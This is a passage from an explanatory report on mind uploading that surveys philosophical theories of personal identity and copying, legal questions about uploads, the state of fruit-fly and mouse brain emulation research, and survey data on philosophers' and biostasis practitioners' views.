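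If Weber is right, gradual uploading offers less than its supporters hope for. Dave₁₀₀ lives in a particular set of chips. Sending him to a data centre would mean copying information to new hardware, and Weber thinks nobody survives that kind of uploading. Neither the copy in the data centre nor any backup would be Dave.

### Minds, animals and forks

Optimists mostly rely on a psychological theory of identity, which says that Ruth today is whoever has memories, plans and character that developed in the right way from those Ruth had yesterday. Weber distinguishes two versions of this theory. The narrow version requires the same brain or other mental hardware to carry the memories, plans and character forward, while the wide version allows any causal route and is the only one a scan can satisfy.

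Olson thinks we are biological organisms, and an organism stays behind when information from it is sent elsewhere. You can't send a shoe by telegraph, he argues, because a material thing can change all its parts over time but not all at once. No computer was ever a microscopic embryo, as a human organism was. On this view, no scan could turn Ruth into an upload. But gradually replacing her brain might not end her existence, since the rest of the animal could live on.

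The organism view has trouble with brain transplants. If surgeons put Ruth's living brain into another woman's empty skull, the patient would wake up asking for Ruth's husband, but most supporters of the view would have to say that she was the other woman. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, raises a different problem by imagining that aliens vaporise our bodies every night as we sleep and rebuild them from new atoms. If we learned of this, hardly anyone would conclude that they were a new person who had come into existence that morning. Walker is probably right about how people would react, though they would have strong practical reasons to carry on as before whether or not they were right about who they were.

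Branching is the main difficulty for psychological theories. If two computers receive the same scan of Ruth, each upload is psychologically continuous with her, but they can't both be her. The usual solution is that psychological continuity preserves identity only if it doesn't branch. Olson points out that nondestructive uploading would then be fatal, since it leaves two people continuous with Ruth, neither of whom could be her. On this view, Martians could end your existence in the middle of a sentence by secretly scanning your brain and running the copy, and neither you nor your friends would notice.

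The philosopher Derek Parfit responded to such cases by arguing that identity is not what matters in survival. If surgeons separated the two halves of a man's brain and gave each half its own body, he argued, neither patient would be identical to the original man. But the man would have with each of them the psychological relation that makes survival worth wanting. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the pessimist's argument.

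Olson tests the reply with a story in which kidnappers will scan his brain harmlessly, run the upload, and then torture either him or the upload, whichever he chooses. Even if he were completely selfish, he would have them torture the upload, but if uploading preserved what matters, he ought to be indifferent. Most readers will probably agree with him. But the upload would wake up remembering that it had made this choice, and would bitterly regret it. The test shows what people want before a scan, when nobody has any experience of branching, and Olson admits he isn't very confident that such reactions are reliable.

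Another view is that there were two people all along. According to the theory of temporal parts, objects are spread out in time as well as in space, so Ruth's childhood is a part of her much as her arm is. Two people who branch on Tuesday share all their parts before then, as two railway lines can share a stretch of track. Both uploads can therefore have Ruth's past without being the same person. The drawback is that the number of people sitting in Ruth's chair today depends on how many copies somebody makes next week.

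### Jake Sullivan and *Hamlet*

Some writers on uploading go further and say that a person *is* a pattern. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks, a shape that lasts while the water changes. Susan Schneider argues against this view in a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. In the novel, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move him into an android. The scan works, but Jake is still lying in the scanner, and he realises that the android has escaped the tumour and he hasn't. Two people now have Jake's pattern and only one can be Jake, so sharing a pattern can't be enough for identity.

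Schneider suggests also requiring continuity in space and time. Jake walks from the scanner to a spaceship along an unbroken path, while the android's history jumps across the laboratory. In another article, Nautilus quotes her as calling uploading "suicide".

The objection works against anyone who says that both men are strictly identical to Jake. It is less effective against Parfit, because the scene follows only one of the two. The android also wakes up, remembers lying down in the scanner, and feels sure that the procedure worked. The continuity requirement also does not clearly exclude every kind of uploading, although Schneider says it does, because a brain that surgeons replace bit by bit inside one skull never jumps from one place to another.

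Walker defends a version of the pattern view by distinguishing types from tokens. Twenty appearances of "the" on a page are tokens of one word, and every paperback of *Hamlet* is a token of one play. The word and the play are types. Walker proposes that Ruth is both a token, which dies with her body, and a type, which survives in any faithful upload. He imagines learning that you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours, and that aliens can make a healthy replica of you but will let only one of you live. Walker argues that choosing the replica would be reasonable because it keeps more of what is important about you, even though you also lose something. This account describes mixed feelings about uploading fairly well, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether they themselves will wake up tomorrow.

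Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can preserve people only if they are abstract in this way. He compares uploading to faxing, which transmits what is on a page while the sheet itself stays behind. A novel can survive by fax but an oil painting can't, and the leading theories of identity, including Locke's, treat people more like paintings.

Olson replies that abstract things, such as numbers, don't do anything, whereas Ruth falls asleep every night. A particular *instance* of a pattern can change, but Ruth's skull and the computer contain different instances. Warby (2021), in *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, identifies a person with the processes that a body carries out. This view avoids Olson's objection because processes can change, but it leaves open what would make the process in the computer a continuation of the one in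 the skull.

Weber remarks that we would have to upload ourselves to find out who is right. Even that wouldn't settle the question, because we would expect an upload to say that it had survived and that it was conscious whether or not either was true.

### Counting a thousand copies

Whether an upload is Ruth is a separate question from how many people there are after the upload. Suppose the scan destroyed Ruth's brain, and engineers start 1,000 copies at the same instant, on separate computers and in identical virtual rooms. The computers are deterministic, so for the first minute every copy has exactly the same thoughts. Then each copy's door opens onto a different town, and a day passes.

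In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in identical states. He calls the possible answers Duplication (two experiences) and Unification (one), and sets aside how many *persons* there are. His first argument for Duplication is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of their brain state happened to exist elsewhere.

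He also considers an infinite universe, in which every possible state of a human brain would almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we did. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure. Bruno, a contributor to an online discussion in 2008, called this part of the argument "wishful thinking". Bruno had a point, because a theory can be true even if it makes ethics futile.

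Bostrom's argument from scientific evidence is harder to dismiss. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers would mistakenly measure 3.1. We trust our own reading because correct readings are far more common. If identical experiences counted only once, mistaken readings would be as numerous as correct ones, and our measurement would be no evidence of the true temperature. Anyone who relies on measurements and believes the universe is infinite needs either Duplication or some other explanation of why measurements work.

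The earlier figure of 100,000 hours of pain, for a nerve treatment tested on 1,000 identical uploads, is based on Duplication. Under Unification, the total would be 100 hours, as long as the uploads remained identical.

The number of computers isn't always the same as the number of experiences, though. Bostrom imagines slicing every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and sliding an insulating sheet between the halves. The signals stay the same, but each half could now carry on by itself if somebody changed the other's inputs, and he thinks this is when a second stream of experience begins. If the sheet leaks at random, the amount of experience may be somewhere between one stream and two. By the same reasoning, a data centre that ran Ruth's upload on paired circuits to catch errors would produce one stream if it combined their outputs after every basic operation and two if it let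 them run separately.

The table gives the count on each view, assuming uploads are conscious and persons. Several entries are inferences, because few of these writers discuss this exact case.

| View | Count in the first minute | Count after a day | Is any of them Ruth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication (Bostrom) | 1,000 streams of experience | 1,000 streams | Left open |
| Unification | 1 stream | 1,000 streams | Left open |
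| Organism view (Olson) | 1,000 persons | 1,000 persons | No |
| Closest continuer, or continuity without branching | 1,000 persons | 1,000 persons | No, because they tie |
| Parfit | 1,000 persons | 1,000 persons | No, but she has what matters in all of them |
| Temporal parts | 1,000 persons | 1,000 persons | Each has Ruth's life as its own past |
| Pattern, if any difference makes a new person | 1 person | 1,000 persons | Only at the start |
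| Type and token (Walker), if types tolerate change | 1 type, 1,000 tokens | 1 type, 1,000 tokens | As a type, yes; as a token, no |

The last two rows show a problem for anyone who counts people by pattern. If the slightest difference makes a new person, Ruth would not have survived an ordinary day. If a pattern can change as much as it does in a day and still be the same person, the 1,000 copies are still one person after a day apart, even if their experiences were very different. Philosophers could reply that Ruth's changes form a single line while the copies' changes do not, but that raises the question of branching again.

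After a day, every other view in the table gives a count of 1,000. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who defended Unification, would still count one, because he thought that there is only one person in all conscious life. Views differ over the count mainly while copies are running in step, and few people would pay for 1,000 workers who all did the same thing. If uploads are persons at all, a population estimate can therefore reasonably count each upload with a separate life as one person. That count does not show that the people who were scanned are still alive in that population.

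### Who keeps the house?

Now suppose Ruth survived the scan and owns a house. Chalmers finds it natural to say that the original keeps the property and the friends, while the upload has some rights of its own. Organism theorists can explain this easily, because on their view the upload is a new person who never bought a house. Walker can explain it too, since Ruth is both the same type and the same token as the buyer, while the upload is only the same type.

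Chalmers admits that Parfit's reply makes the matter less comfortable. If Ruth survives equally as both, it seems fair for each to get half the house, worth $300,000. With 1,000 uploads, an equal division would give Ruth and each upload about $599. Anybody with access to the scan could reduce Ruth's share to almost nothing by running more copies. A sensible law would probably require people to settle the division before a scan, and make whoever ran an unauthorised copy pay for its upkeep.

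Jake Sullivan signs such a contract in *Mindscan*. The android gets his possessions and legal identity, and the original goes to live in a colony on the moon. Jake agrees because he expects to wake up as the android. Schneider's view implies that the person signing is certain to wake up as the original, which makes the contract look much less fair.

Marriage is harder to divide. The upload remembers the wedding and may love Ruth's husband as much as she does. On the organism view it was never married to him, while on Parfit's view its connection with the bride is as good as Ruth's. But a marriage also depends on the husband, who married one woman and might not want to live with two. He could reasonably refuse the upload even if he accepted that the woman he married had survived as the upload. If the scan had killed Ruth, he might see the same upload as his wife, and a closest-continuer theorist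 would agree.

For crimes, Walker thinks the law should follow psychological continuity. He imagines two inventors, McCoy and Hatfield, who hate each other. McCoy kills Hatfield, then steps into a machine that destroys his body and builds a replica. If the law adopted the organism view, it would treat the case as a murder followed by a suicide, and the replica would go free as a new person who had committed no crime. People who believed they would survive replication could then commit murder without fear of punishment. This is a good practical reason to hold the replica responsible, but it doesn't show that the psychological continuity theory is true.

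Walker's rule is hard to apply when the original survives. Suppose Ruth embezzled money on Monday and made an upload on Tuesday. Ruth and the upload both remember the theft, and both may be glad they did it. A five-year sentence for each would mean ten years of punishment for one crime, and with 1,000 uploads the total would exceed 5,000 years. Punishing only Ruth would avoid this, but if she expected to survive as the upload too, she could copy herself to escape part of the penalty. A crime that one of them commits after the copying is simpler, since the other neither did it nor remembers it.

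If engineers delete 999 of the 1,000 copies in the first minute, every memory survives in the remaining one. On a strict pattern view nobody has died, but on most other views 999 people have, although each had lived separately for less than a minute. After a day, each deletion also destroys memories that no other copy has, and after ten years it destroys a life quite unlike the others. A rule that let an owner delete spare copies would therefore need at least a time limit, and an upload that didn't want to die would object to being deleted even within that limit.

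If Ruth agreed before the scan to let the clinic delete the upload after a week, that might not bind the upload any more than her consent to an experiment would. On the organism view, she would be consenting to somebody else's death. The clinic might instead propose to keep the upload and end the biological human's life. If it scanned Ruth harmlessly and killed her a minute later, most people would call it murder, even if the upload were still running. Anyone who agrees has to explain why it would harm her less if the scan itself killed her.

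## What brain emulation experiments have shown

Nobody can yet make the scan that Ruth's upload depends on. Researchers have completely mapped the adult brains of only small animals, such as worms and fruit flies, and the programs based on those maps do a small part of what the animals do.

### The recordings, the map and the model

In a 2025 survey of the field, Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three tasks. The first is to record activity in a living brain. Most neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which researchers track with fine electrodes or with proteins that make active cells glow under a microscope.

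The second job is to map which neurons connect to which. To make this map, called a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. They use software to trace each cell from slice to slice, then correct the software's mistakes by hand, a step called proofreading. The third job is to write and run a program in which an equation describes each neuron on the map.

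A map can show that one neuron touches another at 40 points, but not how fast either cell recovers after a spike. Modellers set values such as recovery speed by fitting the model to recorded activity. They hold back some recordings to test whether the model predicts them.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings | Running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten brains | About half the neurons, for minutes at a time | 136 neurons steer a simulated body towards food |
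| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brains of both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain with simplified neurons; feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain), partly proofread | Up to a million neurons | Patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (0.00007%), with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny regions, in patients | All 86 billion neurons, with mostly guessed wiring |

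Sceptics of brain emulation usually cite the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 quotes the sceptics' complaint that there is "still no convincing digital worm". The main obstacle is a shortage of recordings of the worm's neural activity. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own diameter every second, and no software can keep track of all the cells. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

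### One equation for every neuron

The fruit fly has far more neurons, but a model of its brain has produced more impressive results. The FlyWire Consortium finished a map of a female fly's brain in 2024. Proofreading it took about 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a running model of 127,400 neurons built from the map.

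They treated all the neurons as identical "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. Each unit works like a leaking bucket that tips over when it is full. Its voltage v changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

where V is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. When an upstream neuron spikes, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells. It goes up if the upstream neuron is of an excitatory type and down if it is inhibitory, and the change fades within milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. By these equations, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input from about 160 excitatory synapses to fire, or fewer if several spikes arrive in quick succession.

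Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one of the model's electrical constants, which they set to 0.275, and took the others from earlier work. They did not train the model to behave like a fly.

They first switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, so the result depended on the map and not just on the network's size.

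The model also predicted results that nobody had yet observed. One group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, was thought to attract flies to food. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though not when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then bred flies whose Ir94e neurons they could switch on with light, and found the same pattern. The model was also right about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses. Imaging in live flies confirmed the model's prediction that only the first group would excite the cell strongly, which synapse counts alone probably would not have suggested.

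### What the 91% measures

In March 2026, Robohorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026) reported that the founder of Eon Systems claimed "91% behavioral accuracy" for a virtual fly. Eon's technical account gives no such score, but the number matches one in the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues, whose model had no virtual body. The 2024 figure is the share of 164 model predictions that agreed with experiments, not how often a virtual fly behaved like a real one. The predictions were mostly yes-or-no claims about particular cells, such as whether a cell responds to sugar or whether activating it extends the proboscis.

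Many of these predictions were easy to get right. In the largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the flies extend the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of those did. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92, or 87%. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy across the remaining predictions, outside this test, was 84%, as Shiu and colleagues point out.

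That is still remarkable for a model with one adjustable number. But the model covers only two reflex-like behaviours, while a real fly also walks, flies, courts and learns. The model's neurons are also all silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them.

### A fly in a virtual body

Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, announced that it had connected the model to a simulated body. A co-founder posted a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. In *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, Nemitz (2026) described the fly as "a real copy" of a biological brain. Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

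Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which the company posted a few days later, is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to existing models of the fly's visual system and its body, which has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, of which a real fly has more than 1,000. In the program, one type of these neurons sets the walking speed, two types steer, and others start grooming or feeding.

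These signals go to separate controllers that move the legs. Programmers had trained the controllers to imitate the movements of real flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each signal would affect the body. The team calls the visual input "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does, and says that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon released code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but had not released the new part, the link between that model and the body. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

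The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that very little of the simulated fly's behaviour came from the wiring map. A simulated body with built-in routines for walking and grooming can turn almost any input into fly-like behaviour, perhaps even the output of a random number generator. The arena was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The critics compare the demonstration to a puppet, with the wiring map switching on ready-made routines.

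They did not test the random generator, so this is only a suspicion. Eon could test it by shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did in 2024, and seeing whether the virtual fly still reached the food. Eon mentions no such test in its account, but it concedes most of the criticism and says the results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. Feeding and grooming had already worked in the model before it had a body, so the video provided little new evidence about the brain.

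### The male fly

A stronger result came on 3 September 2026, when *Cell* published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), which maps the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. The nerve cord is the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, and the map used for Shiu's model did not include it. Researchers can now trace the pathways that Eon's fly lacked, which run from the eyes and antennae through the neck to the neurons that move the legs.

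The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue, and proofreading took about 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

Scientists have mapped more or less every neuron in a male fly's brain but not all the connections, although UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* announced that they had mapped "every connection". The software detected 312 million connections, but only 40.1% of them have a proofread neuron at both ends. That is about 125 million, the total that Januszewski and Jain (2026) give in *A connectomics milestone*. Most of the gaps are on the receiving side, where nobody has matched the synapse to an identified cell. If the gaps are spread evenly, the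 map will still show which connections are strong and which are weak. That may be enough for a model like Shiu's, but it would not be enough to reproduce one particular fly exactly.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect wiring map would leave out much of what makes a brain work. Shiu's model estimates how strongly one neuron affects another from the number of synapses between them. The real strength also depends on the receptors and other molecules at each synapse, and electron microscopes show little of these. Software must also predict from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

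Neurons also release chemicals that drift beyond the synapse and act on other cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on worms in which researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The wiring often failed to predict how signals travelled, largely because of such chemicals. Shiu and colleagues found signs of the same thing in flies. Their model failed to predict that a type of neuron called Usnea is needed for feeding. When they disabled a gene that cells use to make these chemical signals, but only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been switched off.

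A map of a brain also shows its connections at only one moment. Brains learn by changing the strength of their connections and by growing and losing synapses, but the connections in Shiu's model never change. A simulated fly that cannot learn may still look realistic in a short video. If Ruth's upload couldn't learn, it would have all her memories of teaching but could never remember a new pupil's name.

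The fourth omission is the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on another fly map, published in June 2026, that traces how the nervous system connects with the rest of the body. The map suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, so a brain alone would lack part of the system that produces the fly's movements.

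Schons argues that any real emulation must include wiring, accurate neural activity, learning, and the effects of hormones and some cells other than neurons. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

### Seventeen years or five

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical charity Wellcome, proposed a complete wiring map of a mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. According to Schons's summary of the estimates, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome estimated that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

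In January 2026, Schons wrote that three advances could make the same map possible in about five years for $100 million. The first is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to as much as 20 times its normal size so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. The second is protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

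The saving on proofreading makes the claim worth taking seriously. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion by 80 gives $90–260 million. But imaging at Wellcome's price would add at least $200 million, so the total would fall to $100 million only if the new microscopy is also much cheaper and the barcodes reduce proofreading further. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions", which is closer to these figures.

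The starting figure of 100,000 person-years is uncertain too. It works out to about three hours for each of 70 million neurons, but Schons says that proofreading a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. If 40 hours were typical, PATHFINDER would still leave about 17,500 person-years of work, which would cost more than $100 million.

No group has used these methods on a whole mouse brain. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Some of the optimism also comes from groups with a stake in the outcome. E11 Bio (2024), for example, develops the barcodes and emphasises that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of the older approach. Earlier projects are another reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later funded a ten-year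 project with related goals, worth about €1 billion. Both produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

### Eighty-six billion neurons

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. At Wellcome's rate, proofreading a map of a human brain would take more than 120 million person-years, so such a map will be possible only if computers do almost all the work. Schons extrapolates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion. He also guesses that the first complete human emulation might cost tens of billions, which would require the price of mapping to fall well below that. He warns that his projections could be far off.

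Enough funding might eventually produce the map, but possibly not the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will make it extremely hard to record every neuron in any mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Someone building an upload from Ruth's preserved brain would have to infer from each cell's shape, connections and molecules how it behaved when she was alive. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

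Experiments on zebrafish may show whether a brain can be emulated from its wiring. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish while it responded to what it saw, then imaged the wiring of the same brain. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has released a preliminary dataset combining activity and wiring from one fish. If a model built from the wiring could predict the recorded activity, that would be better evidence for uploading than any video of a virtual fly. If the model failed, researchers could try adding molecular details to find out which ones matter.

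A large enough computer can already run 86 billion simplified neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University did it on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed, for about five minutes of simulated time. They estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of an author's own brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The result had as many neurons as the author but presumably none of his memories. (Later sections deal with the computing power that accurate emulations would need.)

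### Does any of this bear on consciousness?

None of these results shows that an emulation would be conscious. A virtual fly would extend its proboscis towards sugar whether or not it tasted anything. Even a functionalist need not think that Eon's fly has any experience, because it is far from functionally equivalent to a real fly. Its simulated neurons are all alike, the simulation leaves out brain chemistry, and separate software moves the fly's legs.

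The experiments do bear on whether uploads are feasible, which depends on how much of the brain's fine detail an emulation can ignore. Shiu's results suggest that a few reflexes need surprisingly little detail, since treating all neurons as identical and counting their synapses was enough. The failures with Usnea and the drifting chemicals in worms suggest that other functions need more. Nobody knows how much detail is needed for remembering a wedding or changing one's mind.

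The results show even less about personhood. A fly does not reason about its future, so even a perfect emulation of one would not. No one has tried to emulate a particular fly, either. Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions on other flies, because mapping had already destroyed the brain that supplied the wiring. This was fine for their purposes, because different flies respond to the taste of sugar in much the same way. But an upload has to capture whatever makes one person different from another, and even between genetically identical worms of the same age, up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, as Emma did, and so not to be any particular person.

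### How to test Ruth's upload

Ruth's upload would be a person emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's fullest sense only if it could pass for her among people who knew her. A short conversation would be a poor test, since a chatbot trained on her letters might fool her old colleagues for an hour.

A better test would use memories that left no written trace. Before the scan, Ruth and her friends could each record private events and seal the records. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a language model trained on a diary would probably invent an answer about a childhood event missing from the diary, while a true emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't. Ruth has also forgotten some things and misremembers others, so the upload should make her mistakes as well as get things right.

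The testers would also have to decide how closely the upload must match Ruth. Ruth herself would answer a long questionnaire slightly differently in March and in June. A reasonable standard is that the upload should differ from her no more than she differs from herself a few months apart, and much less than her sister does. It should meet this standard in situations that none of the data cover, and go on learning for years at about the rate she would have. An upload that did all this would be a person emulation by any behavioural standard, though people would still dispute whether it had experiences.

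The Carboncopies Foundation would also want to check that the neurons in an emulation fire in the same patterns and sequences as those in the original brain, including when the subject isn't performing any task. This would help to expose a program that produced Ruth's answers by some other method. The testers would need recordings from Ruth's living brain for comparison, but present methods could record only tiny regions.

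## What philosophers, scientists and the public believe

Even if Ruth's upload passed every test of memory and character, people would disagree about what it was. Surveys give some idea of how opinion already divides and how courts and voters might treat uploads. They can't show whether an upload would be conscious, because no respondent has met one and a majority can be wrong about something none of its members can check.

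### Survival or death

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. Both surveys asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, but only the 2020 survey asked about uploading. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the full wording of the uploading question: "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

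| Question | Who answered | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 931 philosophers, from 99 departments | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 648 philosophers, from comparable departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | About 1,575 philosophers, from the full survey | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Uploading, 2020 | Just over 1,000 philosophers, from the full survey | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

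In the first two rows, "other" includes people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer.

Most of the apparent turn against the teletransporter between the first and third rows comes from a wider sample. The 2009 survey covered a fairly small group of leading departments, while the 2020 survey went to 7,685 philosophers around the world, of whom 23% completed it. In the comparable departments, survival was still slightly ahead in 2020. Among philosophers who took both surveys, survival fell only from 39.5% to 35.9% and death rose from 32.9% to 33.8%, so they were not much closer to agreement after eleven years.

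About twice as many of the surveyed philosophers said that uploading is death as said that it is survival. A random sixth of them had to answer this question and the rest could choose to. Enthusiasts among the volunteers evidently didn't distort the result, because the philosophers who had to answer gave almost the same percentages as the whole group. Adjusting for the gender and specialisms of those who didn't respond to the survey changes the figures by less than one percentage point.

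Fewer philosophers think people would survive uploading than the teletransporter, probably because uploading raises an extra doubt. The teletransporter produces another living brain, so the only issue is whether the traveller is still the same person. With an upload, one can also doubt that the computer has a mind at all. The correlations in the 2020 data fit this explanation. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two answers always went together, and 0 that they were unrelated.) Philosophers who thought people would survive uploading also tended to think they would survive the teletransporter (0.65), to hold a psychological theory of identity (0.36) and to think that AI systems could be conscious (0.36).

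Philosophers' views on the teletransporter already differed sharply by theory of identity in 2009. Among supporters of a psychological theory, 67% thought the passenger would survive and 22% thought the passenger would die. Among supporters of a biological theory, the figures were 12% and 70%. Among those who held that identity is a further fact, beyond any facts about bodies or psychology, they were 33% and 47%. (The early summary that gave these figures put survival at 38% overall, slightly higher than the table does.) These philosophers were mostly applying theories they had adopted for other reasons, so their answers are only as reliable as those theories.

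The uploading question is also ambiguous. A philosopher could choose "death" because she thought the upload would be a new person, or because she thought it would feel nothing. "Replaced" could mean that a surgeon replaces the brain neuron by neuron or that a scanner destroys it all at once, and Weber thinks Dave could survive the first but not the second. Most of these philosophers would apparently say that Ruth's death certificate was correct, but the survey doesn't show whether they would also let a company delete her upload.

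### Conscious machines

The 2020 survey had no question on whether an upload would be conscious. The closest question was which groups on a list have "some members" that are conscious. For future AI systems, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consciousness and 27% rejected it or leaned against. For the AI systems of 2020, the figures were 3% and 82%. For flies, 35% accepted or leaned towards consciousness, slightly fewer than for future AI systems, and 38% rejected it or leaned against.

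This was an easy test for machines to pass, because one conscious machine, of any design and at any date, would be enough. Godfrey-Smith could answer yes, thinking of brain-like electrical hardware, and still deny that an upload on an ordinary computer would feel anything.

Philosophers' answers to two related survey questions don't show whether they think uploads would be conscious. One question asked about theories of consciousness. Functionalism was the most popular choice with 33%, while dualism had 22% and the identity theory, which equates conscious states with brain states, had 13%. But some functionalists might think that a particular emulation left out details that matter, and Chalmers, who is a dualist, thinks that uploads would be conscious. The other question was about the Chinese room. Only 18% said that the room understands Chinese and 67% said that it doesn't, but the room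 is not a brain emulation.

### People who preserve brains

People involved in biostasis have a more personal interest in the answer. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people, usually after legal death, in the hope that later technology will revive them. Whole brain emulation is one proposed method of revival. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 people who work in the field to fill in a questionnaire, and 22 did.

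One question asked what they thought of emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it to be revival with continuity of experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it not to be revival. Overall, 73% at least leaned towards revival and 23% at least leaned against, almost the reverse of the philosophers' views.

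The practitioners were asked the less demanding of the two questions, because they could imagine brain-like hardware if they thought it necessary. That removes an objection that Tononi and Koch would raise to an ordinary computer. The questionnaire also told anyone who would never want biostasis to answer as someone they knew who had signed up for it, so some of the 16 favourable answers may be guesses about what an enthusiast would think. Only 22 people answered, so even if they were a random sample, the true share of practitioners with a favourable view could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten.

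On average, the respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. They gave 53% to molecular nanotechnology, which would rebuild a body almost atom by atom, and 23% to repairing the body's cells. They were asked to estimate only technical feasibility and to set aside whether preservation organisations, or humanity, would last long enough. Their estimates therefore imply that a particular patient's chance of waking up as an upload is lower than 62%.

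McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who thought biostasis hopeless would be unlikely to work in it, and that some respondents' careers may depend on its funding. Several of the paper's authors run or work for preservation organisations.

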